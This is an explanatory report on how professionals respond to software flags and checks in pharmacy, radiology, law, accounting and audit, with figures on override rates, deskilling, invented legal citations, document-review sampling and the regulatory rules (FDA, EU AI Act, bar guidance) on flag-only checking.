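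Doctors did much worse with alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, they overrode 78% of 4,120 such alerts, and only 29% of the 289 overrides the researchers reviewed were appropriate. If that sample is typical, doctors wrongly dismissed more than half of all the kidney alerts. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who received fewer. Alert fatigue could explain this difference, but so could differences in patients, since a doctor who sees many people with stable kidney disease may have good reason to keep prescribing the same drug. The kidney alerts were only about 2% of the 197,288 alerts the system raised in three years, so any fatigue probably came mostly from the others.

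When a doctor overrides an alert, the prescription usually stays as written. Overrides therefore waste time and lose much of the alerts' possible benefit, but they make prescribing less reliable than before only if doctors also start to assume that a prescription with no alert has been checked. Doctors in the Harvard practices accepted about 9,900 alerts over three years. Some of these surely prevented errors, but not all of them can be counted as prevented errors.

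### When errors are rare

When errors are rarer, the precision of a tool's flags falls and people become worse at finding errors themselves. The table shows the precision of a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It also shows the share of targets that people working without a tool missed in a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites.

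| Share of items with an error or target | Flag precision | Targets people missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 7% |
| 10% | 67% | 16% |
| 1% | 15% | 30% |

In the last row, 1,000 items contain 10 errors. The tool flags 9 of them and about 50 items without errors, so 9 of about 59 flags are correct.

Wolfe and Van Wert propose that searchers who rarely find anything miss targets because they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Even trained readers missed 30% of the known cancers that Evans and colleagues planted in a hospital's normal workflow.

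People see more false alarms just when their own attention is weakest. That seems a strong argument against flags, but weak attention is also an argument for them, because a tool doesn't get bored. In the pharmacy model, the worse people are at finding errors alone, the less sensitive a tool has to be for a flag-only check to reduce errors. If professionals fix 95% of flagged errors, an unaided reader who catches 93% of errors (the first row of the table) needs a tool with a sensitivity of about 98%. One who catches only 70% (the last row) needs about 74%, so a 90% tool is good enough for the second reader but not the first. The second reader loses this advantage if poor precision makes them dismiss too many flags. With the 90% tool, they have to fix more than 78% of flagged errors.

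### Losing the skill to check

All of this assumes that the professional's unaided ability does not change. A full check is a safeguard only while people can still find errors the tool misses, and a study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that this ability may decline. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers only procedures that doctors carried out without AI, before and after several centres began to use software that marks possible polyps.

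The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about one patient fewer in every 17. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and thought overreliance was part of the cause, Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune.

The study was observational, and its authors stress the limits of that design, according to a media release on Scimex. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. The patients before and after were different people, and although the analysis allowed for age and sex, they may have differed in other ways. Once a centre has the software, the colonoscopies still done without it may not be typical. Doctors' workload or the mix of doctors could also have changed. It is also hard to tell a loss of skill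 from a loss of effort, and a doctor who has only become less careful without the software might recover quickly.

Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, suggests the opposite. It followed detection for three years at a single centre where half of the endoscopy units had the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls its findings "a reassuring signal". This study was also observational, so the question remains open.

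Detection in the Polish study fell by about a fifth. In the pharmacy model, if a pharmacist's unaided catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 80% to 63%, a full check with the 90% tool would leave 1.6 errors per thousand prescriptions instead of 1.3. That is still far fewer than the 4 the pharmacist left before the tool arrived, but on a day when the tool was out of order, the pharmacist would leave 7.4. A moderate loss of skill therefore does little harm while a good tool is running, but a great deal when the tool fails or the error is of a kind it can't detect.

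### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone. Critics of human review sometimes cite this as evidence that combining people with AI doesn't work.

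The same analysis found that people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. This comparison is more relevant to most regulated work, because the AI can't sign off on it. The first result matters to people who could legally let the software decide alone.

People working with AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at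 judging when to trust the AI.

Later experiments broadly fit this pattern. The pharmacists who checked pills were more accurate alone than the weakened AI was, and even more accurate with its help. But in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who judged every statement with the AI's help did no better than the AI alone. Accuracy rose when the AI's judgment was final for statements on which its confidence was high.

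That last finding is also relevant to a gap in the research that Vaccaro and colleagues point out. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed a small average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone, which could be due to chance. The breast screening trials divide the readings on a far larger scale, though they compare the result with two radiologists rather than with the software alone.

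Results varied enormously around the average, many of the participants were not professionals, and the analysis covers performance on the task, not time. The AI systems are also old. Newer ones will more often be better than the person, and if the pattern holds, people will then more often make the AI's answers worse. That risk is much smaller for a professional who is still better than the tool at the task.

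### Which remedies have a measured effect?

Telling people more about the tool is the easiest remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed performance. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, found that trying to shape radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms made no significant difference to their errors. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports that people made worse decisions when they knew how accurate the software was, although its participants had no medical training.

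Severity tiers are meant to reserve interruptions for the most serious problems. The experiments on compliance support this idea, since fewer false alarms should make people respond better to the remaining alerts. The evidence from practice is indirect. In the Harvard practices, unimportant interaction alerts had already been screened out, and the 60% override rate was near the bottom of the range for such alerts. In PRAIM, radiologists changed their decision after nearly half of the rare warnings. But people may not respond even to top-tier alerts, as AI Consult's red alerts showed. Tiers can also add to the problem of silence if people take a low tier to mean that an item is safe.

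Checking a random sample of unflagged items corrects very few of the tool's misses. In the pharmacy example with the 90% tool, a flag-only check leaves 2 errors among 933 unflagged prescriptions. Rechecking a random tenth of these takes about 93 minutes and catches one error in every six batches on average, or one in nearly ten hours of checking. Sampling is useful for finding out whether the tool has become worse, so that somebody can change the threshold or return to a full check.

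Planted errors could do more, because they make errors less rare. Suppose a professional checks 1,000 items, 10 of them wrong. Adding 100 items with planted errors would raise the error rate from 1% to 10%. At the miss rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the number of real errors missed would fall from 3 to 1.6. That is about 70 extra checks for each additional real error caught, not counting the work of making the planted errors and removing them afterwards. At a minute per check, this would take about 70 minutes per error, compared with 50 minutes for a full check with flags in the pharmacy example. This is only a projection, and it would fail if professionals learned to recognise the planted items. Planting a handful each month takes much less work and shows how attentive people are, but it would hardly change the error rate.

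Asking people to decide before they see the tool's advice has the most direct experimental support. In the second experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 20 volunteers saw the software's marks either from the start or only after making a first decision, which they could then change. They missed fewer cancers when they decided first, especially where the software had marked the wrong place, without raising more false alarms.

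The second look has to be compulsory. When the volunteers in the first experiment could choose whether to see the marks after deciding, they looked at them for only 34% of mammograms. They missed more cancers than when the marks were there from the start (32% compared with 26%), but had a lower false alarm rate (17% compared with 30%).

Part of the gain may have come from looking twice, since volunteers who made a decision first then saw every mammogram again, marked or not. People may also search less thoroughly at first when they expect help. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, people who knew that marks would follow covered less of the image in their first search than people who expected no help.

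## What has been measured in law, accounting and audit?

Most of the evidence on how professionals respond to flags comes from medicine or the laboratory. The evidence is much thinner in law, accounting and audit, partly because these fields have no test like a biopsy to settle whether a contract clause or ledger entry was right. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark from the companies Mercor and Ramp, notes that few benchmarks test AI on real accounting work. Even a good benchmark tests the software without an accountant using it.

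The available studies measured quite different things:

| Work | Errors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Law students drafting with AI | Partly (grades and invented content) | Yes |
| Legal research software | Yes | No |
| Bookkeeping with AI, field data | No (level of detail instead) | Yes |
| Bookkeeping with AI, pilot experiment | Yes | Yes |
| Audit firms that hire AI specialists | Indirectly (corrected accounts) | Indirectly (fees and staff numbers) |
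| Software that ranks ledger entries | Yes (planted anomalies) | No |
| Tools in use at the largest UK audit firms | No | No |

### Legal drafting

There are two randomised trials in law, and both tested AI help with drafting rather than flagging items for checking. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a trial from the summer of 2023 in which 60 law students did four tasks like those junior lawyers do. The students were randomly assigned to use GPT-4 for some tasks and no AI for others. The graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

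| Task | Change in grade (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −12% |

The time savings were large and consistent, but grades changed little. Even the largest improvement was smaller than the step from a B+ to an A−. Weaker students gained more in quality on the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, but everyone saved roughly the same amount of time. The students correctly guessed which tasks the AI had helped with, whereas most of the translators in QE4PE didn't notice that highlights had helped them.

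Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, according to Michigan Law (2025).

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the working paper's results for 127 students. Both tools cut the time spent on five of the six tasks, by 14–37% with Vincent and 12–28% with o1-preview. Both also raised the overall quality of the work on four tasks, by 8–15% with Vincent and 10–28% with o1-preview. The higher grades came mostly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, so they do not show an equal gain in reliability. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the one clear improvement came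 with o1-preview on a task where students analysed a single document they had been given.

The trial's time savings are a safer guide than its productivity figures. The working paper reported productivity gains of up to 115% with Vincent and 140% with o1-preview, while the published abstract gives a range of 50% to 130%. If Vincent's largest quality gain and largest time saving had come on the same task, dividing quality by time would give a productivity gain of about 83%. The reported figures may be higher because a few very fast students can raise an average of individual ratios.

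The researchers also counted invented content in the finished work and found 11 instances with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent, in roughly 250 assignments for each tool. If invented content were equally likely with either tool, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not firm.

vLex, which makes Vincent, announced the result in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), claiming that its product hallucinated less than humans. The working paper *AI-Powered Lawyering* instead states in its abstract that students with Vincent produced roughly as much invented content as students without AI. The Vincent group had only three instances, so a difference of one or two would mean very little.

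Neither trial shows how many AI mistakes the students noticed and corrected, and hasty checking may explain some of the time saved, as it may with AI-written clinical notes. Choi and colleagues regard their time savings as a lower bound because tools improve and lawyers gain practice. That is probably right for drafting, but a lawyer who opens every cited case before signing may save less time than the students did. Few students had much reason to check that carefully, since they had no client or judge.

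### Invented citations and the software that checks them

Courts have punished lawyers who did not check AI-generated citations. Magesh and Surani (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe a New York lawyer who faced sanctions in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and they note that many similar incidents followed. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with filings that cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. Some of the real ones did not contain the words quoted from them, or did not support the argument. The solicitor had relied on his client's research, done partly with AI. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

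Those papers contained three kinds of error, and software can check two of them almost mechanically. It looks up the citation in a database and compares the names, court and year to find out whether the case exists, and it searches the judgment for the quoted words. Both checks are quick and give a definite answer, though an incomplete database will cause false alarms for real but obscure cases.

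Deciding whether a case supports the point takes legal judgement. A cited sentence may only be the judge's description of the losing side's argument, or a higher court may have later rejected the reasoning. A language model can offer an opinion on this, but that opinion may be wrong. Like a highlight, a citation check also can't reveal an omission, such as a leading case that goes against the client.

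In the London case, a simple database search would have flagged the 18 missing authorities but not the other 27. A lawyer who took the lack of a flag as approval would still have filed misleading papers. A citation checker could therefore save time on confirming that authorities exist, and would catch the most embarrassing errors, but somebody would still have to read the unflagged authorities, which is the slowest part of the job.

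In 2023, LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations for its AI research tool. *Hallucination-Free?* tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters, and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source cited did not support it, so an answer with a working link to a real case could still count. The versions tested date from 2024, and the tools have surely changed since. They also write answers rather than check a lawyer's citations, so the figures are weak evidence of how well citation checkers work.

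A newer test outside law suggests that a model's own confidence cannot replace such checks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave each of 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100, and about 21 of them were wrong. Software that flagged answers with a confidence below 90 would have flagged none of them. The paper also distinguishes a citation, which the model merely asserts, from a "receipt", which points to an exact place in a fixed file where someone else can verify the claim.

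### Reading the documents that software leaves out

Lawyers in large lawsuits can estimate what a tool missed. Each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from its files, which are often too numerous to read in full. Lawyers mark a first batch as relevant or not, and software learns from these decisions and ranks the rest. The lawyers then read from the top until relevant documents become rare. Finally, they read a random sample of the documents they haven't read.

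Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers read the 20,000 that the software ranks highest and find 8,000 relevant ones. They then read a random sample of 1,500 from the remaining 80,000 and find 15 relevant documents, or 1%. That suggests the software left about 800 relevant documents in the remaining 80,000. The sensitivity of the whole process is 8,000 out of 8,800, or about 91%.

With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant documents among those not flagged runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%. That corresponds to between 450 and 1,300 missed documents and a sensitivity between 86% and 95%. The lawyers read 21,500 documents instead of 100,000, which saves 78% of the reading. This process is close to a flag-only check, with a small extra check to estimate how many relevant documents were missed.

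The estimate depends on how accurately people read the sample. If they found 15 relevant documents but recognise only 80% of them, the sample contains about 19 and the pile about 1,000.

Even if the lawyers found no relevant documents in the sample of 1,500, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.2% of the rest were relevant, which still allows for nearly 160. Missing that many would matter little if they had already found 8,000 relevant documents, but if they had found only 200, they may have missed more than two in five. The calculation also treats all relevant documents as equally important, although a single missed email could decide the case.

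### Bookkeeping and confidence scores

The main field evidence in accounting comes from Choi and Xie (2025), *Human + AI in Accounting* (Jung Ho Choi of Stanford, not the Choi of the legal trial). They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and midsize firms, with data from a company that sells AI accounting software. The software suggests a category for each transaction, and an accountant can accept or change it.

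The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that accountants normally took about 21.6 days to close a month's books, and those who used AI finished 7.5 days sooner, a cut of about 35%. It also reports that extensive users of AI spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry, and that users served 55% more clients a week than non-users.

The AI probably doesn't explain all of that last difference. Saving 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week makes room for perhaps a tenth more clients at the old pace, and accountants spent some of those hours on quality checks and talking to clients. Busy, well-organised accountants may also be more likely to adopt AI. Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms chose to use it, and in April 2025 they registered an experiment with about 300 accountants, partly to address this selection problem. The earlier closing date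 also measures turnaround rather than hours of work.

Choi and Xie measured quality by the number of different accounts a firm used to categorise its transactions, which was 12% higher with AI. For example, a firm might split a broad category like payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals (Murray, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*). More detail makes accounts more useful if the entries are right. But the figure doesn't measure errors, because a meal wrongly filed under bonuses adds as much detail as one filed correctly.

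In their pilot experiment, participants randomly assigned to use AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. Of the accounting studies, this is the most similar to the clinical trials. It suggests that AI improves both speed and reliability, although a pilot can't show how large the gains would be in ordinary work.

The software also gives each suggestion a confidence score, and a low score works as a flag. Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. According to Murray, junior staff more often accepted the AI's output even when the software had marked it as uncertain. Researchers quoted by CFO Dive add that some less experienced accountants used good suggestions too little. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI when it proposed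 differing categories for an uncertain transaction.

In terms of the pharmacy model, more experienced staff seem more likely to fix a flagged error. If so, a firm that lets junior staff check only low-confidence transactions would get all of the time saving but much less of the protection. Choi and Xie's field data don't show how often the high-confidence entries were wrong, which a firm would need to know before it stopped checking them.

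Some firms already use confidence scores to choose which items a person checks. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026) describes PredictAP, software that sends an invoice to a person when its confidence in fields such as the vendor or the ledger account is low. According to the article, a model's confidence can be accurate on average without being a good guide to each invoice. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and gives every invoice a score of 90%, its scores are accurate on average but don't help anyone decide which invoices to check.

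Confidence scores can also be too low. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool that reads every statement in an audit instead of a sample. The tool extracted almost every field correctly, but its average confidence score was 0.78. Flagging every field that scores below 0.8 could therefore send auditors many correct fields to check. The paper lists "focused exception review" as an advantage of its own method over high manual effort, but gives no time measurements to support this.

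### Do audit firms with more AI make fewer mistakes?

A company issues a restatement when it has to correct accounts it has already published, which often means the auditor missed something. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 résumés to estimate how many AI specialists the 36 largest audit firms employed. They compared these estimates with restatements, audit fees and staff numbers.

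A fairly large rise (one standard deviation) in the hiring of AI workers was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement and 0.9% lower fees. The number of accounting employees fell by 3.6% after three years and 7.1% after four. In interviews, 17 audit partners said quality was their main reason for using AI, followed by efficiency.

The 0.9% fall in fees may understate how much firms saved by using AI, because they may have kept much of the savings. The fall in staff suggests that they did save labour, and it is larger than the 5.0% fall in restatements. But restatements, fees and staff numbers measure different things, so comparing the percentages doesn't settle whether AI improves audits more than it speeds them up.

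The link to AI tools is also indirect. Fedyk and colleagues measured whom firms hired, not what software an auditor used on a given audit or whether it flagged anything. Firms that hire AI specialists may also have improved in other ways. And errors lead to restatements only if somebody finds them.

Audit firms could answer the question far more directly, since they know which teams used which tool. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, asked the six largest firms in 2024 how they approve and monitor automated tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored tools mostly counted how many teams used them, typically to manage software licences. One firm had targets for usage.

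All six firms tested that a tool worked as intended before releasing it, and most had well-established procedures for this. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form, while others put them in training or guidance. Such tests show that software works as designed, but not whether auditors who use it find more misstatements or finish sooner. The firms told the FRC that they wanted to develop ways to monitor such effects, and they may have made progress since 2024.

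### What lies outside the first hundred entries

Auditors have to test journal entries, the individual postings that make up a company's accounts, partly to look for fraud. A ledger may hold hundreds of thousands of entries, and a team can examine only a few in detail. Software can rank them by how unusual they look, and the auditors then check the most unusual first.

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, tested which postings ranking methods put at the top of a list. They planted five kinds of anomaly in the real ledgers of four companies. The largest ledger had 279,975 postings, about 1.5% of them planted. Three of the methods did almost perfectly by the usual standard, with an average of 98 anomalies in the first 100 postings. But on average at least 95.8 of those were the same kind, a posting to an account that the company had never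 used before.

Flag precision was thus 98%, while sensitivity was a little over 2%, because the ledger contained about 4,200 anomalies and a list of 100 could include only a small fraction of them. The list also gave the auditor almost no information about the other kinds of anomaly, such as extreme amounts or odd payment periods, which may point to quite different risks.

Gronewald and colleagues therefore propose a score that caps the credit for each kind of anomaly at an equal share of the list. With five kinds and 100 entries, each kind can earn at most 20 points. A list with 96 anomalies of one kind and 2 of another scores 22 (20 + 2). A list with only 30 anomalies scores 30, as long as no kind appears more than 20 times. On the largest ledger, the method that scored highest on this measure found only a third as many anomalies as the three leaders.

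A method can miss a whole kind of anomaly well beyond the first hundred entries it ranks. On a public ledger of 102,429 artificial entries, the method that found the most anomalies in its first 1,000 did not reach one kind until position 4,641 in its ranking. Two methods with much lower precision reached all eight kinds within the first 1,386. An auditor with time to check 1,500 entries would have seen every kind of anomaly with either of the less precise methods.

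Letting the software learn from the reviews did little to widen the range of anomalies it found. On the same ledger, feedback raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The model learned from entries near the top of its own list, so it mostly got better at finding the kinds it already found. The hit rate alone would therefore overstate how much the tool had improved.

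A random sample from outside the list would reveal anomalies the list missed. In the largest company ledger, nearly 1.5% of the postings ranked below the top 100 were anomalies, so a sample of 200 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Real misstatements are much rarer. If one posting in 2,000 were wrong, an auditor would need a sample of about 6,000 for the same chance, which is more than most teams could read.

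## Do professional rules allow checking only the flagged items?

An audit team may leave most of a ledger unread because the auditor signs an opinion on the accounts as a whole, but a pharmacist is responsible for every prescription and usually can't hand over one that nobody has checked. In the pharmacy example, checking only the flagged items took 201 minutes instead of 1,000. If a rule requires a check of every item, the pharmacy loses that saving, and responding to the flags adds 134 minutes.

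Laws on AI rarely settle whether professionals may check only the flagged items. The American and European rules mostly govern how companies design and sell the software, and leave professional bodies and courts to decide how much a person has to check.

### Pharmacists, auditors and lawyers

California's pharmacy regulations require a person to check every item. A pharmacist has to verify and document whatever a technician does in dispensing a prescription. Software that compares the pills with the label can help with that check but can't replace it. In hospitals, specially trained technicians may check other technicians' work on single-dose packs once a pharmacist has approved the order, but a person still checks every pack.

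International auditing standards let auditors test only some items, but they treat a sample differently from a selection. In a sample, every entry has a chance of being chosen, so the auditor can draw conclusions about the whole ledger. If the auditor picks entries because they look unusual, or because software ranks them as suspicious, the results are not evidence about the rest. An auditor who examines the 100 most suspicious postings out of 279,975 therefore still needs evidence about the other 279,875, such as a random sample or tests of the company's controls.

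The standards also require a file that an experienced auditor from outside the team could follow. For a flagging tool, that presumably means recording the threshold, the reason for choosing it and what the team did about each flag. The FRC has issued guidance on documenting AI tools, which seems necessary because few of the large firms recorded a tool's limitations when they approved it.

American lawyers have more room for judgement. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is advisory, and the amount of checking it recommends depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool's contract summaries against a subset of the contracts and found them accurate does not necessarily have to read the whole set. For court filings, however, lawyers should, under the opinion, review the AI's analysis and citations and correct errors, including a failure to cite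 controlling authority, which a citation checker would not reveal.

Under the opinion, a tool made for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. Mississippi's bar adopted the opinion's sentence word for word, but an article in the National Law Review calls the guidance wrong. The criticism is reasonable, since the legal research tools tested in *Hallucination-Free?* gave a false or unsupported answer at least 17% of the time.

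Past experience with a tool is also weaker evidence than it feels. A tool that is wrong 17% of the time has about a 16% chance of getting ten answers in a row right. A lawyer who carefully checks 30 answers and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. Answers the lawyer used without checking are not evidence, because nobody knows whether they were right.

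Lawyers in large lawsuits can leave most documents unread because they use a random sample to estimate what they have missed. There is stronger evidence, from a randomised trial, for the move to one radiologist for most Swedish mammograms, and a person still reads every image.

### Clinical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software meets four legal criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding, explains how the agency interprets them. To stay outside the definition of a device, the software must:

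- not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings
- work with medical information such as diagnoses, test results and guidelines
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement
- let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Alerts about drug interactions can meet all four. So can a flag for low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low.

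The fourth criterion concerns whether the maker intends the software to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations. It doesn't oblige doctors to carry out that review. It also applies only to the recommendations that the software presents, so when no alert appears, the doctor has no recommendation to review.

The FDA includes errors of omission in its account of automation bias, and it recommends that software show missing or unexpected data. This should help in some cases, since a doctor who sees that the record contains no kidney test will know that the absence of a kidney alert means little. But if the record is complete and the software misses the problem, the doctor has no such warning.

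The guidance is strictest about urgent decisions. According to the FDA, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Moving it to the fourth makes little practical difference, and the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

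Software that analyses an image always fails the first criterion, so the marking tools in mammography are devices. Federal regulations divide such software by what it does:

| Category | What the software does | What remains for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | The radiologist's own review of the images |
| Diagnosis | Describes a lesion, for example as suspicious for cancer | Decisions about diagnosis and treatment |
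| Triage | Alerts clinicians to scans that may be urgent | The usual reading of every scan |

The rules for triage software are the most explicit about unflagged cases. The software may not remove a case from the reading queue, and the ordinary standard of care still applies to every case by default. If a hospital stopped reading scans that had no alert, it would be using the software for a purpose outside its category. The alerts can save a stroke patient several minutes, but radiologists still can't legally skip any scans.

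### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight of them. The company that develops a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article does not specify how many of the system's outputs a person must check.

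The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd from camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even this duty, the article's strictest, covers only the flags, because the two people must check the matches the system makes but not the faces it failed to match.

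The wording of Article 14 therefore does not rule out flag-only checking. But people who see only flagged cases would struggle to notice if the system started missing cases it should flag. An organisation working this way would probably need to check a random sample of unflagged cases to meet the requirement to detect anomalies.

The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. In the experiments, telling people more about a tool has rarely improved their decisions, so there is also little reason to expect much from awareness. A manager who doubles the number of cases people must check per hour could do more harm than any warning could offset.

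None of these requirements apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

### Which flagging tools count as high-risk?

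Stand-alone systems are high-risk only if they serve a listed purpose in one of eight areas, which include employment, essential services and the administration of justice. Much private legal and accounting work falls outside these areas. For example, an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering does not count as acting for the police.

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk rules if it meets one of four conditions in the European Commission's *Article 6*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates each of them:

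| Condition | Tool that could qualify | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Ranking documents or labelling them "less useful" |
| Improves finished human work | Flags errors or contradictions in that work | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detects departures from past decisions | Compares completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
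| Preparatory task | Finds the relevant law and internal guidance | Recommending a decision in a specific case |

The second and third conditions are the most important for flagging tools, and both apply to work that a person has already finished. A tool that checks an official's completed decisions may therefore be exempt, but one that scores new applications so that officials can approve the low-risk ones with little checking almost certainly isn't, because its scores would influence the decisions. European law thus regulates tools that mainly add reliability more lightly than tools that mainly save time.

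The third condition also makes each flag take longer to handle. Before the tool can influence a completed decision, a person must carry out a "proper" review, which the Commission describes as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must reconsider the elements of the original assessment as well as the discrepancy, and the tool must explain the discrepancy as well as flag it. If such reviews took ten minutes per flag instead of two, the full check in the pharmacy example would take 1,670 minutes instead of 1,134.

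The second condition is harder to apply than it looks in the table. The Commission writes that an improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. But flagging a miscalculated benefit is useful mainly because an official may then correct the payment, which changes the claimant's position. The draft seems to allow the tool to point out the mistake as long as the official decides what to do, though a cautious lawyer could read it differently. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

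Companies can't avoid the high-risk rules just by having a person make the final decision. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. Splitting a product into harmless-looking parts doesn't avoid them either, because the Commission assesses the combined system.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them or predict things about them, can't be exempted under any of the four conditions. If a European benefits office used flags like those in Chohlas-Wood's simulation, software that compared the wages an official had entered with the payslip might be exempt. The simulated tool could not find hidden income, and software that predicted which claimants were likely to hide it would probably count as profiling. Medical devices that are high-risk under the rules for regulated products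 can't use the conditions either, so a breast screening service couldn't use them to exempt its software from Article 14.

High-risk systems are allowed but carry more duties. A provider that claims an exemption assesses the system itself, and must document the assessment and register the system. The exemption's effect will therefore depend largely on how often national authorities ask to see the documents.

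### When the tool misses an error, or the professional dismisses a correct flag

In a negligence claim, a court generally asks whether the professional took as much care as a reasonable colleague would have. Suppose the pharmacy tool doesn't flag a tenfold overdose and the patient comes to harm. If the rules require a check of every prescription, a pharmacist who says "the software didn't flag it" has a poor defence, because they come close to admitting that nobody checked. A pharmacist who checked but overlooked the dose is in a better position, since careful people also miss rare errors. But they may struggle to prove they checked carefully, because a signature doesn't show how thorough the check was.

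The defence is stronger where the profession accepts that people won't check everything. A lawyer can show the sample used to estimate how many documents the search had missed, and a screening service can point to a trial. Such evidence shows that the method was reasonable before anyone knew the outcome, though it doesn't excuse carelessness in the individual case.

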